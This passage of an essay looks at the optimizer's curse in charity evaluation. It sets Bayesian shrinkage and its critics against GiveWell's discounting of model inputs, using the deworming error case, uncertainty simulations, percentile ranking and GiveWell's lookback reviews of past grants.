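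Karnofsky argues that a donor can sometimes judge a giving opportunity without knowing the average value of all giving opportunities. If the estimate is uncertain enough, its adjusted value will be close to that average, so the opportunity is unlikely to be extraordinary. This argument works if the donor accepts one reference class for all opportunities. Someone who thinks that projects in a neglected field are typically 100 times better than health charities will shrink her estimate toward a much higher number.

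The argument also doesn't rule out charities that try to prevent extinction, and Karnofsky says he has long considered the field promising. His prior is about the expected value of actions, which can vary much less than their outcomes. He would expect several of 100 investments by a naive investor to make enormous gains, but still expect each one to lose money on average. A donor who has learned enough about the people and issues involved may have good reason to support a project with a small chance of success.

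### When nobody knows the prior

Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, rejected a general Bayesian solution in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepted that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and measured results, but donors rarely have either. He borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for a supposedly simple solution that requires something people don't have, in this case a well-founded prior.

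Many of the probabilities that donors use are what Smith calls "hazy". One atheist might put the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 10 percent, another at 1 percent and a third at 0.001 percent. All three mean that it is unlikely, but their expected-value calculations could differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Such a prior can decide the result even though it contains little information.

In a more practical example from Smith, trials show that a vitamin supplement works at one dose, and a charity gives out three times as much. An analyst could assume a 50 percent chance that the extra dose helps more than proportionally and a 50 percent chance that it helps less, but she would only be turning her ignorance into numbers. She would do better to ask a vitamin expert. Smith also criticises Karnofsky's reliance on an intuitive prior. Smith thinks Karnofsky could do the calculation if he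 could describe his prior, and that otherwise he is exercising ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't call it a Bayesian adjustment.

An evaluator who applies the correction properly can still be disappointed if her prior is bad. This can be shown with coins, in an example adapted from one that a reader of Smith's essay gave on the Effective Altruism Forum. The evaluator wants the coin most likely to land heads. She knows that one coin does so 75 percent of the time. She also has 30 fair coins, but she doesn't know they are fair and considers every possible bias equally likely. She flips each of the 30 three times. If a coin lands heads all three times, Bayes' rule gives her an 80 percent chance of heads on its next flip. At least one of the 30 will do this about 98 percent of the time, so she will nearly always choose a fair coin over the better one.

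A critic in the same discussion replied that the example only shows that she lacked information. Every method starts from unproven assumptions, and a donor who avoids stating a prior still has to decide how far to trust each estimate. The critic also questioned Smith's practical advice to compare several models, test them where results are measurable, and learn more about the subject. The critic's objection was that an analyst evaluating randomly chosen charities should do all of this too, even though the optimizer's curse wouldn't affect her. Smith answered that extra models are worth more when uncertainty is high and someone is choosing the top option.

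Smith doesn't claim to have a formula, and his critics are right that he offers no rule for deciding between two charities when the models disagree. But they don't supply the missing prior either. Another participant suggested checking whether a charity still ranks first under a range of reasonable priors, which at least shows a donor when her choice depends on a number she can't defend.

### Two attempts to compare causes

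Lewis tried shrinking estimates from different causes. He started with GiveWell's old figure of $45 per disability-adjusted life-year for malaria nets, or 2,222 years of healthy life per $100,000. Assuming that GiveWell's estimates capture 90 percent of the real variation, he multiplied the logarithm of 2,222 by 0.9 and converted it back, which raised the estimated cost to $97. For The Humane League, an animal charity, he thought the evidence justified a weight of only 0.4, which cut the estimate from 3,400 animals spared per $1,000 to about 25.

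However, these results depend on the units. Multiplying a logarithm by 0.9 shrinks the estimate toward 1, so Lewis implicitly assumes that a typical programme saves one year of healthy life per $100,000. If he had measured years per $1,000, the adjusted cost of nets would have been $61, and with years per $1 million, $122. The Humane League's figure is even more sensitive. Counting animals per $100,000 would have reduced it to about 1.6 per $1,000. Lewis acknowledges that the method needs a mean, but hoped that its value would matter little for estimates far above average.

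Dickens set his priors explicitly in a 2016 spreadsheet, using the direct benefits of cash transfers by the charity GiveDirectly as his unit. Before shrinking, research on AI safety looked about 100 times as valuable as animal advocacy. But the AI safety estimate was much more uncertain, and after shrinking, animal advocacy came out ahead, at about 20,000 units to AI safety's 10,000. When he lowered the prior median for every cause to 1 unit, both values fell by a factor of more than 80, to 240 and 119, but the ranking stayed the same. He also found that a prior with a longer tail would make uncertain projects with high estimates look much better. A third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals, had seemed the best until he found an arithmetic mistake that had thrown its estimate off by several orders of magnitude.

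### Spreading money across worldviews

In 2026, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, commented on titotal's essay about the optimizer's curse. He said the curse was an issue for his organisation too, and was one of many reasons he still found worldview diversification attractive. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of spending everything on the cause with the highest estimate. For example, one outlook might give priority to people alive today and another to future generations.

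Another commenter thought the curse was a minor problem compared with the very large real differences between causes. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* had made a similar argument about individual programmes, expecting errors to follow a bell curve because an experiment averages many measurements. But an estimate for a whole cause is usually a product of several guesses, so its errors multiply and can also span several orders of magnitude, as Dickens's arithmetic mistake shows.

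A foundation comparing malaria nets with work to reduce extinction risk may know which estimate is less reliable, but not how much less reliable it is or what average to shrink it toward. Splitting the budget limits the harm from getting those numbers wrong, but it doesn't correct the estimates.

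## How GiveWell adjusts its estimates, and what its critics want instead

GiveWell mostly compares health programmes in poor countries, where it has far more data than anyone has on extinction risk. It corrects for uncertainty by discounting individual figures in its models before it calculates a total. Its treatment of deworming shows why it came to distrust published figures and how much the size of the discount affects its estimates.

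### From $3.41 to $326

In 2011 GiveWell staff obtained the spreadsheet behind an estimate in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work from the World Bank, the World Health Organization and others. The estimate put the cost of treating soil-transmitted worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year, which made the treatment the second most cost-effective health programme in the book. Many organisations, including Giving What We Can, cited the book's deworming figures. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five mistakes in the calculation, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43.

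Nearly all of the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet used a prevalence of about 22 percent among Latin American children aged 5 to 14, when the correct figure was about 0.23 percent. The calculation counted every child at risk as a sufferer, which inflated the number 20-fold. It also divided the cases expected among a million children by about 209,000, which inflated it almost fivefold again. The impairment was given a severity of 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where death is 1, because someone had swapped two entries in an official table.

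GiveWell's first corrections missed one of the five errors, and at one point its staff calculated a cost of $529. They thought even the final figure of $326 was too high, partly because the calculation ignored long-term effects. Their own best estimate was $30 to $80, so the published figure was still roughly 9 to 23 times too favourable. GiveWell chose to check this estimate partly because it ranked so high and didn't fit what staff knew about deworming. They were therefore more likely than usual to find a large error, and the result doesn't show how accurate the book's other estimates were.

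### Why GiveWell multiplies the income effect by 0.13

The case for deworming now depends mainly on income. Researchers followed up children from a school deworming experiment in Busia, Kenya, and found that treatment had raised their adult incomes by about 10 percent. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment. Nobody has replicated the result elsewhere, and it seems implausibly large given the treatment's modest effects on years of schooling and other outcomes that might explain it. GiveWell (2017) also discusses a 2015 review of 45 trials by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The reviewers found "substantial evidence" that treating all children in an affected area doesn't improve average nutrition, school performance or survival.

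In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell staff describe starting with a prior of about 1 percent for the effect on income, considering the trial's result of about 10 percent, and settling on about 1.4 percent. The result was nine percentage points above the prior but moved the estimate by only 0.4 points, so the shrinkage factor α is about 0.04, not the 0.13. If the errors and the true effects both follow bell curves, this implies that the errors are between four and five times as widely spread as the true effects GiveWell considers plausible. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. If the prior were 2 percent instead of 1, with the same α, the best guess would be about 2.4 percent, and the estimated benefit would rise by about 70 percent.

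*Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), by SoGive, another charity evaluator, warns that such informal methods could count the same piece of evidence more than once, because it could influence several of the guesses.

A large discount can also be used to answer unrelated objections. In *Deworming and decay*, the Happier Lives Institute asked why GiveWell assumed that the income gains from deworming stay constant, when the data suggested that they shrink over time. GiveWell replied in part that it had already discounted deworming conservatively. But that discount was for doubt about whether the effect is real, which is a separate question from how long it lasts. In 2022 GiveWell awarded the institute $20,000 for the critique, which it expected to lower its deworming estimate by 10 to 30 percent.

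### Discounting each input

GiveWell's models typically multiply the size of a problem by the share a programme prevents, then divide by the cost. GiveWell applies any discounts to these figures first, and the result is a single best guess, expressed as a multiple of the value of cash transfers. The discounts depend on the quality of the evidence. GiveWell accepts the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, but multiplies the effect of vitamin A supplements on deaths by 0.74. It compares charities' reported costs with those of similar programmes. For the number of deaths from a disease, it usually relies on outside models that already smooth out noisy survey data.

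This is enough to prevent expected disappointment if every input is a posterior mean and the remaining errors are independent. The product of the means is then the mean of the product, so the total is also a posterior mean. If the errors are correlated, multiplying the means can give the wrong total. Suppose malaria kills either 4 or 8 of every thousand children, and nets prevent either 40 or 60 percent of those deaths, with even odds in both cases. Multiplying the averages gives 3 deaths prevented per thousand children. But if the two high figures go together, and so do the two low ones, the true average is 3.2. If each high figure goes with a low one, it is 2.8.

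Uncertain costs can cause much larger errors, because the model divides by them. A reader of GiveWell's blog gave the example of a vaccination reminder that is worth $2 and costs either $0.10 or $1 to send. Dividing by the average cost gives $3.60 of benefit per dollar. Averaging the two possible ratios, 20 and 2, gives $11. If both costs are equally likely, $11 is the right expected value for a donor with a fixed sum to spend. The reader sensibly recommended finding out the cost.

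titotal objects that GiveWell checks programmes one at a time, whereas the optimizer's curse comes from choosing among them. This wouldn't matter if the totals were true posterior means. But GiveWell's researchers set the discounts by judgment, and they will be too lenient with some programmes. Suppose ten programmes are all really worth 10 times cash, and the discounted estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a spread of 3. The highest estimate will average about 14.6. A reviewer who looked at that programme alone might find nothing unreasonable in its model.

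GiveWell has also found inputs that it had not discounted. Bed nets work less well where mosquitoes resist insecticide, and GiveWell estimated resistance by averaging all the laboratory tests from each country. In many countries, the share of mosquitoes that died ranged from 0 to 100 percent between tests. Based on these averages, GiveWell reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59 percent in Chad but by only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. It thinks the data were mostly noise and that it may have directed money away from Chad as a result.

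GiveWell found a similar problem with rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Its figures implied that the virus caused 2 percent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36 percent in Bauchi, Nigeria. But a rotavirus vaccine had reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54 percent in an Indian trial. Dividing data by region, age and disease worsens the optimizer's curse because it leaves less evidence for each estimate and creates more estimates to choose from.

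### Shrinking the total

Tanae Rao's *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* proposes correcting the final estimate instead. The analyst gives every input a range of possible values and a probability for each part of the range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the programme's cost-effectiveness, producing a distribution of possible results. The analyst then shrinks the estimate toward a prior, and shrinks it more if the distribution is wider.

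Rao tried this on GiveWell's top charities, using simulations from a 2022 project with Sam Nolan and Hannah Rokebrand. The prior was a bell curve with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 units of value per dollar, where one unit equals the value of doubling someone's consumption for a year. New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated, fell from second place to fourth.

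The result depended on how much of the uncertainty Rao counted. New Incentives stayed second when Rao reduced every standard deviation to an eighth of its full size, but it fell to third at a quarter and fourth at half. Counting only the uncertainty that is easy to measure can also be unfair. One charity might rely on precise trials from a different setting, and another on less precise trials from the setting where it works. An analyst who counts only the trials' statistical error will penalise the second charity and ignore the main doubt about the first.

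Rao calls the approach rough, doubts that bell curves suit either the prior or the estimates, and no longer endorses every argument in the post. The prior is the main weakness, for the reasons Chris Smith gave in 2019. The approach also starts from GiveWell's model, which already contains discounts, so it may correct for some errors twice.

### Ranking by a low percentile

Noah Haber shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its models. He recommended running the same kind of simulation but ranking programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, the value that 80 percent of the results exceed. This method needs no prior for the total. Programmes with more uncertain estimates rank lower because more of their results fall far below the average.

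Suppose programme A has an estimate of 10 times cash with a spread of 2, and programme B has an estimate of 12 with a spread of 6. Their 20th percentiles are about 8.3 and 7.0, so Haber's rule would select A. If these are raw estimates, A may well be the right choice. For example, with a prior mean of 5 and a spread of 4 in the programmes' true values, shrinkage would reduce A to 9 and B to about 7.2. But if 10 and 12 are already posterior means, B has the higher expected value and selecting A would be the wrong choice.

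GiveWell's main objection, in a December 2023 report by Adam Salisbury, was that ranking programmes by a low percentile would penalise the same uncertainty twice, because GiveWell has already discounted its inputs. If it had to correct totals, GiveWell would rather remove those discounts and shrink each total toward a prior for that programme.

A low percentile also doesn't reflect the size of an unlikely benefit. A programme with a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 times cash, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 10 times cash. Its 20th percentile is zero, and would still be zero if the possible benefit were ten times as large. GiveWell sees deworming somewhat similarly. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* quotes its view that there is "a small chance they may lead to large income gains". Even so, GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities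 because of the uncertainty, after already multiplying the income effect by 0.13. A public list of recommendations may reasonably require more certainty than an individual grant, and GiveWell continued to fund some deworming.

GiveWell also argues that people judge single inputs better than totals. Its staff have some idea of how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income, but much less of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. If they corrected only the total, they would no longer have a best guess for each input, and simple mistakes would be easier to miss. The 2011 investigation partly supports this. Staff found the errors by asking whether a fifth of children could have such a severe impairment, but they had started looking partly because the total seemed too good and another study had put the cost at $280.

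GiveWell did agree that simulations would help show how uncertain its estimates are. It planned to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs, and in some cases for the overall estimate. In its example, bed nets in Uganda are 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a range of 7 to 27, so GiveWell thinks there is about a one in four chance that the true figure is below 7. Its range for the malaria death rate among young children is 0.3 to 0.9 percent, so that input alone could halve the main benefit or raise it by half.

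### Evidence from outside the model

All of these corrections assume that the model includes the right things, but GiveWell (2025) describes a case where it didn't. In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32 percent to 6 percent over roughly a decade of treatment. GiveWell's model assumed that without its funding, children would face the same risk of infection as before the programme began, so it probably overestimated the value of continuing. SoGive raised another possibility, that some dewormed children earn more by taking jobs that others would have had. Counting only gains from self-employment reduced the 10.9 percent income effect to about 3.7 percent. A simulation that leaves out these possibilities will give too narrow a range, even if it is run many times.

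GiveWell responds to the optimizer's curse with cluster thinking. It considers a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of each, instead of relying on one chain of calculation. Staff ask whether experts they trust support a programme, whether the explanation of how it works is convincing, and whether the charity has a good record. The cost-effectiveness estimate still counts most, but one bad assumption in it is less likely to decide a grant. GiveWell points to political forecasting and finance, where people have succeeded by combining different approaches.

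A critic objected in 2026 that success in combining forecasts doesn't show that combining decisions works. The objection has some force, because election forecasts all predict the same number. Averaging them can cancel their errors, and the election result shows which forecasters deserve more weight. GiveWell has to combine factors that measure different things, such as an expert's enthusiasm and an estimate of deaths prevented, and it rarely learns which was the better guide. It concedes that it has no settled way of weighing such factors consistently.

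The argument for cluster thinking is stronger when separate sources provide evidence about the same fact. In GiveWell's 2011 post on critical inquiry, Karnofsky preferred checking where a charity's account could turn out to be false over making several formal estimates, which tend to share data and simplifications. An independent survey later provided such a check for one of GiveWell's largest water grants.

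### How the estimates have held up

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. The table shows results for five grants, taken from three GiveWell reports: *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), the *Lookback* on chlorine dispensers, and *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). Multiples are relative to GiveWell's older benchmark for cash transfers.

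| Grant | Prediction | Later estimate | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria | 11 times cash; 4,300 deaths averted | 25 times; 7,900 deaths | Cost per child was about $20, not $40 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 24 times cash; 2,200 deaths averted | 2 to 11 times, depending on the state; 450 deaths | Less vitamin A deficiency, and more children getting supplements anyway |
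| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi | 7 times cash | 5 times in 2025, before further bad news | Fewer people used the dispensers |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | About 25 percent fewer child deaths | Very close to that | – |
| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | No multiple given | About as cost-effective as expected | Clinics' supply of the antibiotic rose from about 50 to 90 percent |

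The later figures are estimates too. GiveWell corrected its first two reviews within two weeks because a mistake had roughly halved the number of deaths it credited New Incentives with preventing. The New Incentives review used updated costs and enrolment data but no new trial of whether the programme reduces deaths. The review of nets came closer to measuring results. Campaigns reached different Congolese provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare death rates among children born just before and just after the nets arrived.

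The dispenser grant shows that a discount can be too small. In 2022 GiveWell lowered its estimate of the number of users by about 10 percent, in case the charity's monitoring overstated use. Independent data from Kenya then suggested much lower use, and GiveWell's September 2025 review reduced the overall number by about 20 percent. By June 2026, GiveWell thought that only about a third of the expected number of people had been chlorinating their water. If nothing else changed, that would reduce the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from 7 times that of cash transfers to a little over 2 times. GiveWell attributes most of the gap to field staff not following the monitoring plan, for example in how they chose households. It didn't renew its support in Malawi and Uganda, and Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and cutting it to 55 percent of its reach in Uganda.

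GiveWell has been slow to publish the percentile ranges it promised. In 2024 one of its researchers acknowledged that it had not yet added ranges for the totals, and said it would. In the dispenser review, GiveWell varies one input at a time. Uncertainty about the effect on deaths gives a range of 4 to 6 times cash, but this leaves out uncertainty in the other inputs. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on deworming in India does give a range for the total, of 2 to 16 times cash around a best guess of 8. Neither example shows that GiveWell now routinely publishes such ranges for its top charities. The *Lookback* also can't show whether 0.13 is the right discount, because GiveWell had made no estimate for these grants at the time and didn't re-examine the effect on income.

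Single cases like these can't show whether an error came from the optimizer's curse or from something else. New Incentives became cheaper partly because Nigeria's currency fell, and the dispenser estimate relied on faulty monitoring. GiveWell may have funded the dispensers partly because that error made them look good, but it could have made the same mistake with only one programme to consider. New Incentives did better than predicted, although Rao's adjustment would have moved it down the ranking. But the curse is a claim about averages, so one success is only weak evidence against it.

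A better test would need many grants, picked by GiveWell without regard to how they turned out. It would also need results for programmes that GiveWell evaluated but didn't fund. General optimism would make the estimates too high in both groups. The optimizer's curse would make them too high mainly among the programmes GiveWell funded, and underestimates would be more common among those it turned down.
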